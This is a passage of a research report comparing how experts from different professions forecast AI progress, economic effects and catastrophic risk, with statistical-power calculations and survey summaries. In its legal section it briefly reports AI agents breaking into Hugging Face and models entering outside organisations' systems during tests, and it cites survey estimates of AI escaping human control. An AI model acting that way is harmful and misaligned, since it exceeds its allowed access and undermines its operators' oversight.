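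The institute could use a permutation test to check whether the professions' forecasts differ. It would shuffle the labels "computer scientist", "economist" and so on among the experts, count the significant results, and repeat this thousands of times. Each expert's answers would stay together, so the shuffled data would have the same overlaps as the real data. If, say, a fifth of the shuffles produced 32 or more significant results, there would be no detectable difference between the professions.

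### How large a gap could the panel have missed?

A test that finds no difference may have included too few people to detect one. Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. Researchers usually want a power of at least 80%.

The gap is measured in standard deviations, which describe how spread out individual answers are. If experts' answers vary a lot, the averages of two small groups will differ by chance, so a real gap must be large to stand out. For groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the smallest gap that a test will detect 80% of the time is roughly 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) standard deviations. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, from the 5% significance threshold, and 0.84, from the 80% power.

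For example, the institute asked in one LEAP question what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, and the median expert said 18%. The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points in the experts' central estimates. The last column of the table applies that spread to each pair of groups.

| Groups compared | Sizes | Smallest gap detected four times in five | Gap on the work-hours question |
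|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists and policy researchers, whole panel | 76 and 119 | 0.4 standard deviations | 6 points |
| Computer scientists and policy researchers, Wave 2 | 63 and 97 | 0.45 | 7 points |
| All experts and superforecasters, Wave 2 | 277 and 58 | 0.4 | 6 points |
| Two fields in a 64-person panel split five ways | 13 and 13 | 1.1 | 17 points |

The second row matters because not everyone answers every survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 participating experts, 62 fewer than the total for all three waves. In a panel like the Australian one, if lawyers said 10% and engineers said 20% on a question with this spread, a test would still miss the difference more than half the time.

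LEAP could easily have missed a gap of three or four points on any single question, but small gaps on every question would have raised the number of significant results across all 408 comparisons. By a rough calculation, if every pair of professions had differed by 0.2 standard deviations on every forecast, about 85 comparisons would have been significant. The actual count was 32, which is closer to what gaps of 0.1 standard deviations would produce. That count would also fit a gap of 0.4 in about 20 comparisons and no gap in most of the others. So the professions cannot have differed moderately on everything, but they may well have differed substantially on a few questions.

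The comparison with superforecasters supports this reading. It had about as much statistical power as the comparison between computer scientists and policy researchers, yet superforecasters differed significantly from experts in about 30% of the forecasts, usually by expecting less progress. The median expert thought driverless cars would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster said 8%. Superforecasters expected more than experts did from AI-discovered drugs, forecasting that they would bring in 45% of sales of recently approved drugs in 2040, compared with the experts' 25%. The panel was therefore large enough to detect gaps like those between superforecasters and experts, but such gaps rarely appeared between professions.

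Correcting for multiple comparisons would not help much. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 408 tests, a result would count only if it had about a 0.01% chance or less of arising by luck. False alarms would almost disappear, but the smallest gap that could be reliably detected between 76 computer scientists and 119 policy researchers would rise from 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations.

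Similar forecasts may also be wrong in the same way. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. The best result at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Before the survey closed, Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, close to the level all three groups had expected only by December.

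The same survey, Wave 8, repeated a question from Wave 1 about how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of past technologies. On a scale where credit cards are level 7 and electricity is level 8, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The gap roughly halved in nine months. A single survey can therefore exaggerate a difference between groups, since the difference can reflect when they updated their views as well as what they know.

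### Economists and AI specialists on the economy

LEAP's first three waves mainly covered AI itself, while *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) covered its economic effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 27 AI industry staff, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, which let them separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the economy.

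Participants considered three scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it is an effective collaborator that can do almost any freelance programming job that takes a person five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Participants estimated the probability of each scenario and forecast each economic measure, both overall and within each scenario. On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance.

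In most of their results, Karger and colleagues combine industry staff and policy researchers into one group of 52 "AI experts". Those results compare economists with AI specialists, so they don't show whether industry staff differ from policy researchers. Even if the group had been split, comparing 27 people with 25 could reliably detect only gaps of at least about 0.8 standard deviations.

| Median forecast | Economists | AI specialists |
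|---|---|---|
| Yearly US economic growth, 2025–2029, overall forecast | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Yearly US economic growth, 2045–2049, overall forecast | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Yearly US economic growth, 2025–2029, if AI progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Yearly US economic growth, 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Unemployment in 2050, if AI progress is rapid | 6% | 8% |
| Workers' share of national income in 2050, if AI progress is rapid | 45% | 40% |
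| Median household income in 2050, if AI progress is rapid | $100,000 | $95,000 |

The two groups gave almost the same forecasts for the near future but differed when they had to imagine very capable AI several decades ahead. In that scenario, the AI specialists expected both more growth and worse results for workers, so they can look like optimists or pessimists depending on whether the question is about growth or jobs.

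These gaps are still small compared with the uncertainty within each group. For growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress, the typical economist gave a 10th-to-90th percentile range of 1% to 7%, which mostly overlaps with the typical AI specialist's range of 2.3% to 9.3%.

Karger and colleagues also divided the total spread of the economists' forecasts for growth around 2030 by source. About 84% came from individual economists being unsure of their own forecasts, 16% from economists expecting different growth in the same scenario, and only 0.3% from their giving different probabilities to rapid progress. For the AI specialists, the last two figures were 14% and 0.5%. Within each group, people disagreed far more about what advanced AI would do to the economy than about whether it would arrive.

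The researchers acknowledge a weakness in this result. Each scenario combines many abilities, from writing novels to unloading dishwashers, so two people may have pictured different machines under the same label. Some of the disagreement about effects could therefore be disagreement about what AI will be able to do. The researchers think the problem is small because people who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by expecting faster progress in mental tasks than in robotics.

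Economists and AI specialists made similar forecasts but disagreed more about policy. Karger and colleagues asked whether the American government should guarantee a job paying at least $15 an hour to any adult who wants one. About 14% of economists said yes, compared with 35% of AI specialists and 57% of the public. But about 70% of both expert groups supported retraining for displaced workers.

### Forecasts of harm

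The economic study is a reason for caution about LEAP's early results. If experts disagree mainly about what capable AI will do, they could agree about how quickly AI will improve and still disagree about its dangers. The institute did not intend the early waves to focus on harm. One of its researchers explained in an online forum discussion of *Introducing LEAP* that the institute tends to study risk in separate projects, with people who know the particular danger well, but would add some risk questions later.

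*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports results from Wave 9 of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

The threshold is lower than it may sound, because a single plane crash can kill more than 50 people. Very few events cost $100 billion, so most events that meet the threshold would probably do so because of the number of deaths. Experts and superforecasters mostly expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Fewer expected transport accidents or deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

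Both groups also estimated that if such an event happens by 2050, there is a 50% chance that it happens by 2035 and a 25% chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% gives about a 31% chance by 2035 and 16% by 2031. These products are approximate because the two medians may come from different people.

Although experts gave a high probability of a major harm event, 57.5% of them in Wave 8 expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public. The public was the least hopeful about AI but gave the lowest probability of a major harm event. These views can be consistent, because many people in the survey may have been thinking of lost jobs or weaker friendships when they judged AI's overall effect.

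The institute also asked about a far larger AI-related catastrophe, one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Experts gave separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

| Chance of an AI-related catastrophe (median expert) | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Rapid divided by slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

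The institute describes a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100. The ratio for 2030 is much larger, but it is calculated from very small numbers that few people can estimate well. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one grew so large.

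An expert's overall risk estimate depends on how likely they think rapid AI progress is and how dangerous they think AI would be under slow and rapid progress. Suppose, for simplicity, that progress is either slow or rapid, and that an expert accepts the median figures for 2100, which are a 2% risk of catastrophe if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If the expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, the overall risk is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. Doubling the chance of rapid progress to 40% raises the overall risk to 5.2%. Keeping that chance at 20% but raising the risk under rapid progress from 10% to 50% gives an overall risk of 11.6%. Computer scientists and policy researchers could therefore agree about the pace of AI progress and still give very different estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

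The Wave 1 question behind the agreement on pace asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress by the end of 2030. The average expert answered 23%, which Murphy and colleagues describe as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert who was sure that progress would be moderate, yet expected a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, could reasonably have answered 20%.

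The institute's summary of Wave 9 gives no results by profession, so the 62% and the catastrophe figures describe all the experts together. The professions could still differ widely. For example, the median for the whole panel could be about 62% if the medians were 45% for computer scientists, 55% for industry staff, 70% for economists and 80% for policy researchers, or if the professions were in the reverse order. The similarity between experts and superforecasters doesn't rule this out, because that comparison doesn't measure differences among the experts.

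LEAP should be large enough to detect a split of that size. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, groups the size of those in Wave 2 would be large enough to detect a gap of about 14 points between computer scientists and policy researchers. The institute records every expert's profession, and its Wave 2 report includes statistical comparisons by expert category, so it could run the same analysis on the harm questions without a new survey.

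Some Wave 9 questions will also show which profession forecasts better. Experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Policy researchers might do better than computer scientists on this question, though its wording will also affect the result. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, and the institute ruled that this did not count because the models were already on the market. A question about cybercrime will be easier to settle. Experts expected losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025, to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid.

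## How do security professionals, public officials and lawyers judge AI risk?

LEAP has no separate group for security professionals or lawyers. The most detailed evidence on security professionals comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank that surveyed 111 people with experience of US national security. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a majority, 34 people, put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI. This finding combines a forecast with a value judgement.

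### A panel of national security insiders

The institute sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 for a survey of 30 to 50 minutes. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 people completed it, 16 of them in an interview. About 87% were working or had worked for the American government, and half of those had at least ten years' service. Respondents included former under secretaries, retired generals and senior diplomats. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, one of the report's authors, said her institute had found this group very hard to reach (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

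About 93% of the 111 had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. More than half (55%) named technology or technology policy as an area of expertise, compared with 35% for defence and 16% each for cybersecurity and intelligence. Many of them would therefore count as policy experts on another panel. An intelligence analyst or emergency planner who rarely thinks about AI might answer quite differently.

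The researchers acknowledge that people who consider AI an important issue are probably overrepresented. A larger sample recruited through the same networks would have the same bias, although the report's foreword claims that the sample size helped to guard against bias in either direction. The project's funder, the Future of Life Institute, has published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

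The survey opened shortly after Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of its hacking ability, and closed just before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Tkeshelashvili said in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) that the later incidents would surely have influenced the results.

### Misuse, control and catastrophe

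When the researchers asked for the top three threats from AI to American security, 72% of the panel included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came second with 51%. Security flaws in AI systems and people gradually handing decisions to AI tied for third with 39% each. Everyone saw the options in the same order, which may have favoured those near the top of the list.

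The panel's median best guess for when AI would have human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains was 2032, and 80% of the panel expected it by 2035. Each person also gave the years by which they saw a 10% and a 90% chance. Seventeen people put the three dates in an impossible order, for example with the 90% date before the best guess, which suggests that long experience in government does not guarantee skill at expressing uncertainty this way. The researchers kept those people's best guesses and dropped their other two dates.

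The panel's median probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%. Respondents were deeply divided, with the middle half of the answers running from 15% to 75%. The institute's announcement misreported the median as 33% of respondents expecting the scenario to occur. At the launch event, Tkeshelashvili described respondents as "very confident" that it would, though half of them had put the probability at 33% or lower.

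An expert's estimate also depends on what they count as "outside human control." The announcement describes a loss of control with no way to regain it, while the report does not include that condition. An expert who counted any agent that escaped its operators' control for a few hours could reasonably give 75%, while one who imagined a permanent loss might give 15%.

The question about catastrophe specified more than 10 million deaths before 2050. About 40% of the panel put the chance at 5% or more, including 26% who put it at 10% or more. Most of the others chose between 1% and 5%. A majority put the chance of human extinction from AI within 50 years below 1%.

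### A tolerable risk is not a forecast

If experts give a 10% chance to each of a hundred events, anyone can later check whether about ten of them happened. No event can prove an expert's tolerable level of risk wrong, because it is a judgement about what is worth risking. That judgement depends on how much the expert values the benefits, who would suffer the harm, and what other countries would do. Two experts who agree on the facts and both put the chance of a catastrophe at 3% can therefore set their limits at 0.5% and 10%.

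The report's foreword illustrates this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to estimate the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, then decide whether they were low enough to proceed. The Institute for Security and Technology planned from the start to measure both people's estimates of AI risk and how much risk they would accept. Its *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025) listed policymakers' "risk appetites given tradeoffs" among the project's subjects.

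Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked panel members to name the highest chance of catastrophe that society should tolerate in exchange for the economic and strategic gains of leading in AI. About 35% of the panel set the limit below 1%. Another 26% set it at 5% or more, including 12% who would accept 20% or more. About 24% said they were too uncertain to name a limit. If a catastrophe means at least 10 million deaths, a 1% risk means an average of at least 100,000 deaths, and a 20% risk means at least 2 million.

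The researchers then compared each person's limit with that person's estimate of the risk by 2050. The published Australian results lack this kind of paired comparison. But only 56 of the 111 people gave a definite answer to both questions.

| Estimated risk compared with the person's own limit | People | Share of the 56 | Share of all 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 25 | 45% | 23% |
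| In the same range | 9 | 16% | 8% |
| In a lower range | 22 | 39% | 20% |
| No comparison possible | 55 | – | 50% |

The reported 61% combines the first two rows, or 34 people. The share for the whole panel would be 31% if the 55 people without a comparison had all placed the risk below their limit, and 80% if they had all placed it at or above their limit. The institute's announcement presented the 61% as though it described everyone who took part.

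The majority also depends on the nine people who chose the same range for their risk estimate and their limit. Someone who chose "1% to under 5%" for both might have had in mind a 4% risk and a 2% limit, or the reverse. Without those nine, 45% gave estimates clearly above their limit, which is the largest group but not a majority.

An expert whose risk estimate is above their limit may still want the United States to compete. The estimate covers catastrophes caused by anyone's AI, while the limit is the risk they would accept in pursuing American leadership. Suppose an expert puts the total risk at 5% and would accept 2%. If the risk would still be 4% without American companies, because Chinese companies would continue, American restraint would reduce it by only one percentage point.

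The panel's answers on policy fit this explanation. Asked to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, 38% chose a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed, a difference of about three people between the last two groups. But only 10% would give priority to AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous. On AI-enabled weapons, 61% wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements and 10% were opposed.

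### Strategists and local officials

The Atlantic Council, an American think tank on international affairs, surveys a wider group of strategists every year. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reported the results of the survey run from 14 November to 5 December 2025. The 447 respondents came from 72 countries, and about half were American. They worked in business, government, universities and charities, and roughly three-quarters were over 50. All came from the Atlantic Council's own network (Atlantic Council, *Global Foresight 2036*).

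Some 58% of respondents expected AI to match or exceed human cognitive abilities across any task by 2036. Over the next decade, 56% expected AI's effect on global affairs to be positive on balance and 32% expected it to be negative. The negative share was three points higher than in the previous year. The share who named job losses and economic disruption from new technology as the biggest threat to global prosperity rose from 6% to 14%. These figures are shares of respondents, not estimates of the probability of harm.

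Security professionals' forecasts for AI depend heavily on which professionals are asked. About 80% of the American panel expected human-level AI by 2035, compared with 58% of the Atlantic Council's strategists by 2036. Most of the American panel work on AI, unlike most of the strategists. The American panel also answered about half a year later, after more capable models had been released, and the strategists were asked whether human-level AI would happen rather than to name a year.

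Elected officials know less about the subject and are more willing to say so. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. Asked about AI's effects between 2025 and 2050, about 83% expected more surveillance, 69% more misinformation and 53% a threat to American democracy, while 62% expected AI to be good for innovation.

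Their overall view of AI worsened between 2022 and 2023. The share who thought its effects up to 2100 would be positive fell from 37% to 22%, while the share who thought they would be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations of most risks and benefits but differed more over what to do about them, much as economists and AI specialists did in the study by Karger and colleagues.

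Just over half of the officials (52%) felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and about a quarter answered "don't know" when asked about its effect on international conflict. If a survey required everyone to give a percentage, many of the people who answered "don't know" would have to guess. These officials are also not AI policy experts, since 57% thought it unlikely that they would have to make decisions about AI in the next few years. Their answers show how people with general public responsibilities see AI, but are weak evidence of what a ministry's AI team thinks.

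### What lawyers are asked

Neither LEAP nor the Australian stress test reports lawyers' answers separately, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not include law among the areas of expertise they list.

Governments and companies usually ask lawyers whether a duty applies, who can enforce it and how quickly. The word "risk" can also have a different meaning in law. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* explains that the European Union's AI Act classes some systems as "high-risk" because of their intended use, such as credit scoring, and the most powerful general-purpose models as posing "systemic risk" because of their capabilities and potential impact. A lawyer who says that a model poses a systemic risk is placing it in a legal category that brings certain duties, and may have no view on whether it will cause harm.

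A 2026 dispute shows how lawyers approach such questions. It began in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that the AI Act requires companies with the most advanced models to address serious risks, including cyberattacks and AI acting outside human control. An engineer might think the law obviously covers these incidents.

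The Act, however, exempts research, testing and development on a model before a company puts it on the market or into service. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the two companies' tests. By contrast, Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may still apply to models that companies keep for themselves. She points out that a research model OpenAI used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in.

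The disagreement is about how to apply a few words. If a company's own staff use a model every day, a lawyer has to decide whether the company has put it into service. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI meant its test to stay in a closed environment, but the systems its agents entered were real, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the exemption covers it. Engineers can establish what the agents did, but that alone won't settle which legal description fits.

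It is clearer who can enforce the Act. The European Commission's AI Office gained its powers over these models on 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before they became public, and later handed over documents voluntarily. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in mid-October, nearly three months after the break-in, that the EU was investigating both. By then the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, Constantin writes.

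Legal answers like these can change an estimate of likelihood. Suppose an engineer puts the yearly chance that a company's test agent breaks into an outside system at 20% if nobody enforces a duty to contain it, and at 8% if a regulator does. If a lawyer sees a 50% chance that a court would read the Act as covering such tests, and the AI Office would then enforce the duty, the combined estimate is 14%. If the lawyer sees a 90% chance, the combined estimate is about 9%.

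### Which results match surveys of technical experts

None of these surveys asked a question identical to one in a survey of technical experts. The table sets out the nearest matches.

| Subject | Security professionals or strategists | Technical or mixed experts | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2050 | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues: 40% of the panel say 5% or more | LEAP: median 1% if progress is slow, 5% if rapid | Over 10 million deaths against over a tenth of humanity; LEAP's figures depend on the pace of progress |
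| Human extinction | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues: most say under 1% | Grace and colleagues: median 5% | Extinction within 50 years against extinction or permanent disempowerment, mostly with no time limit |
| Arrival of human-level AI | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues: median 2032 | Grace and colleagues: 17 or 34 years away, depending on the wording | Surveys from 2026 and 2023; different definitions |
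| AI's overall effect | Aylward and colleagues: 56% say positive | LEAP: 57.5% say positive | Global affairs over ten years against the United States over 20 |

The first row is the most useful because LEAP ran its ninth wave while the security survey was open. Anyone who gives a 2% chance to a catastrophe that kills 800 million people must give at least 2% to one that kills 10 million. LEAP's figures are therefore a minimum for the answers its experts would have given to the security panel's question.

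A rough calculation gives no sign that security professionals are much more or less worried than LEAP's experts. If LEAP's experts gave rapid progress a 20% chance, their overall figure for the larger catastrophe would be 1.8%. They also gave a 62% chance to an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Under the crude assumption that the probability falls by the same factor each time the death toll rises tenfold, it would be about 4.6% for 10 million deaths, which is close to what many of the security panel said. The calculation does not isolate technical opinion, since LEAP's harm figures combine all its professions.

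In the second row, the question put to AI researchers covered both extinction and a future in which people survive but permanently lose power, which many may consider likelier. The researchers' figure is at least five times that of security professionals, but this may greatly overstate how much more worried they are. The difference in the third row could be due to profession, date or both, because AI progressed rapidly in the three years between the surveys. The near-identical figures in the last row come from questions about different places and periods.

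The local officials' answers have no close match among technical experts' estimates. "More surveillance" doesn't specify how much more, and the share of officials who expect it is not a probability estimate. Negative views among the officials also rose by 20 points in a year, so a survey of engineers would need to ask the same questions in the same months to be comparable.

Security professionals and technical experts may differ on how much AI raises the risk of biological weapons. Of the 25 members of the security panel who answered the optional questions on chemical and biological weapons, about 70% thought that AI already meaningfully raised the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or would do so within three years. Melissa Hopkins, an adviser at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said at the launch event that this was more agreement than she usually hears from people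 who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience, according to Mauro. This evidence is limited because her impression comes from conversations and the 25 panelists chose to answer those questions. Some of the panelists also argued that growing and spreading a pathogen is much harder than designing one, a point that laboratory scientists would know more about.

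## Do experts from different fields agree on whether safeguards are adequate?

Most experts surveyed about safeguards against AI harm want more of them. In the Australian stress test, for example, at least 78% of the panel rated government measures inadequate for each of the five threats. But nobody has published a comparison of how technical, policy, security and legal experts judge adequacy. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) comes closest, comparing 25 staff of AI companies with 13 academics and 13 people in civil society. All three groups supported most of the 50 safety practices listed, though company staff seemed less keen than the others on pausing development and on telling governments about a new model before its release.

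### Four questions in one answer

An expert who calls a safeguard adequate is judging whether it works technically, whether the law requires it, whether anyone enforces that law, and whether the remaining risk is low enough to accept. Engineers know most about whether a safeguard works, lawyers about what the law requires, and officials about whether it is enforced. No profession has special authority on how much risk is acceptable, because that is a value judgement.

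Suppose that, without safeguards, a country faces a 10% chance over five years of a serious cyberattack carried out with a new AI model. The government requires companies to test their models for hacking ability and fix any that fail. Testing and fixing every model would prevent 80% of such attacks. The rule covers companies that account for 70% of the risk, and 60% of those companies comply. It therefore prevents about 34% of the attacks (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6).

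| Who judges (invented figures) | What they consider | Risk they expect to remain |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | The tests prevent 80% of attacks | 2% |
| Lawyer | The law covers 70% of the risk | 3% |
| Regulator | 60% of companies comply | 4% |
| Someone who considers all three | About 34% of attacks prevented | 6.6% |

If the engineer, the lawyer and the regulator all considered a 5% risk acceptable, each would call the rule adequate even though the actual risk was above 5%. If they would accept only 1%, all three would call the rule inadequate, but the engineer would want better tests, the lawyer a broader law and the regulator more inspectors. A panel can therefore agree that a rule is inadequate but disagree about why.

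There is some evidence that professions focus on different aspects of safeguards. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) consulted 42 AI risk and safety professionals in nine sectors, then surveyed 44 people, 29 of whom had also been consulted. It grouped 19 respondents from finance, consulting and technology together on the grounds that people in those sectors think of AI risk mainly in terms of operational controls and compliance. It grouped another 14, from universities and independent research organisations, as people who approach risk through experiments and tests of what models can do. A bank's risk manager might ask whether a company has a control in place and has documented it, while a researcher might ask whether the control stops the model. But the paper created these groups partly to make its statistics more reliable, and did not measure how differently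 the two groups think.

Experts may also agree on how well a measure works but disagree on whether it should come first. *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026) asked 54 experts to rate several measures on a seven-point scale. For technical detection of AI-generated content, 29 experts chose 5 or higher, 13 chose the midpoint and 12 chose 3 or lower. None of the measures split the experts into two opposing camps. The paper concludes that experts who disagreed about which measures to choose were disagreeing about priorities, not effectiveness. That may slightly overstate their agreement, since the ratings for detection ran from 1 to 7. Still, which measure a minister should fund first is a separate question from which measures work.

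### The effect of "pragmatic" efforts

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues at MIT and the University of Queensland offers only indirect evidence on whether safeguards are adequate. That evidence is the gap between its two estimates of catastrophic harm by 2030, one under current practices and one with "pragmatic mitigations", the study's term for extra effort.

The researchers invited 826 people, whom they found through conferences, publications, referrals and nominations from participants, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others joined through professional networks or by nominating themselves on a public form. All participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The researchers defined an expert as someone who knows about the harms of AI, so engineers who build AI systems but pay little attention to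 the dangers had less reason to join.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, lists risk managers from large companies, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes and national policymakers among the participants. But most participants were researchers. Of the 227 who named an employer, 156 worked at universities or other research organisations, 12 in government and 9 at frontier AI companies.

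People rated the severity of only those risks in which they claimed expertise. This kept out uninformed guesses but meant that a different group rated each risk, from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain. The researchers warn that specialists may be especially worried about their own field. The opposite happened with overreliance on AI, which ranked eighth out of 24 when the whole panel chose their top three concerns, but 20th by severity as rated by people who claimed expertise in it.

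The table shows four of the five risks the panel rated most severe. "Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or countries racing one another and releasing unsafe systems.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm, current practices | Chance with "pragmatic mitigations" | Proportional fall |
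|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The panel expected more than half of the catastrophic risk from dangerous capabilities to remain after a reasonable effort to reduce it. Under current practices, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and five still had more than 10% with the mitigations. Saeri and colleagues note that the biggest risks had the most room to fall, so a large drop in percentage points doesn't prove that a risk is easy to reduce. Comparing proportional falls partly corrects for this, and competitive dynamics still stands out. One panel member thought AI companies could slow the race cheaply by forming a jointly owned insurer that set minimum safety standards for its members.

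The experts estimated the probabilities, but the researchers did not ask them whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The researchers made that judgment themselves in MIT's summary, which says that most established frameworks for managing risk would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". The full study cites frameworks that include American guidelines on dam safety. Limits meant to protect people who live below dams do not transfer easily to the study's catastrophe category, which also includes a $100 billion loss with no deaths. The study describes 10% as a reference level, not an objective threshold, and warns that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across it.

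### Different policies under one label

The researchers left "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" undefined because a figure, such as a share of national income, might have anchored people's answers. In written comments, experts interpreted the phrase differently. For dangerous capabilities, one listed controls on computing power, capability limits and compulsory tests before release. For the loss of human autonomy, another considered only cheap measures, such as tracing where content came from. A third, writing about cyberattacks, thought the pragmatic answer was for both attackers and defenders to have the technology. A fourth objected to the term "cost-effective", arguing that nuclear regulators do not cut safety to save money.

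Suppose two experts agree that compulsory tests would cut a 20% risk to 10%, and that voluntary guidance would cut it only to 18%. If one assumes compulsory tests and the other voluntary guidance, they will answer 10% and 18% and seem to disagree about how dangerous AI is. Lawyers might think first of legislation and engineers of technical filters, so their estimates could differ even if they agreed on how well every policy works. The researchers published the comments anonymously and without the experts' professions, so readers can't tell from them whether this happened.

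Experts also disagreed about what would count as success. A loss of $100 billion over five years averages $20 billion a year, and one expert wrote that AI-related financial scams already cost more than that. For someone who believes this, catastrophic harm is already happening, and modest measures would have to reverse it, not just prevent it. An expert who was thinking of a million deaths could more easily say that safeguards could work.

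Experts agreed more about who should act. For nearly all the risks, the typical expert rated both the developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards organisations) as highly or primarily responsible. One expert disagreed on fraud, comparing a regulator to a judge, who is not responsible for other people's crimes. Saeri and colleagues think such disagreement is largely about values and that more data would not settle it.

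The closest thing to a direct question about adequacy was a category called "governance failure", which covers laws and oversight that fail to keep up with AI. The experts who rated it put the chance of catastrophic harm at about 14% under current practices. One gave 40%, arguing that weak governance leads to races and unsafe releases. But a weak law does harm only through some other event, such as an attack it failed to prevent, so the 14% estimate overlaps with the estimates for weapons and dangerous capabilities.

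The published results are not split by profession, but the data are public, so someone else could split them if the files link each person's answers to an employer or to declared expertise. Only 44% of the panel claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities, so probably about five government employees and four people from frontier companies rated that risk. It would be more useful to compare all company staff (roughly 17 people) with all researchers (roughly 69). By the formula applied earlier to LEAP, even that comparison could reliably detect only gaps of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more.

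A comparison between professions should use the first-round answers, because seeing the panel's ratings could have made the professions' later answers more similar. Grouping people by the risks they claimed to know might also produce larger groups than grouping them by employer, although many claimed both technical and policy expertise.

### Earlier ratings of specific measures

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) avoided the problem of vague policies by asking about 27 specific measures. Of the 303 experts invited, 76 completed the survey. Respondents judged how well each measure would reduce four risks based on the EU's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm.

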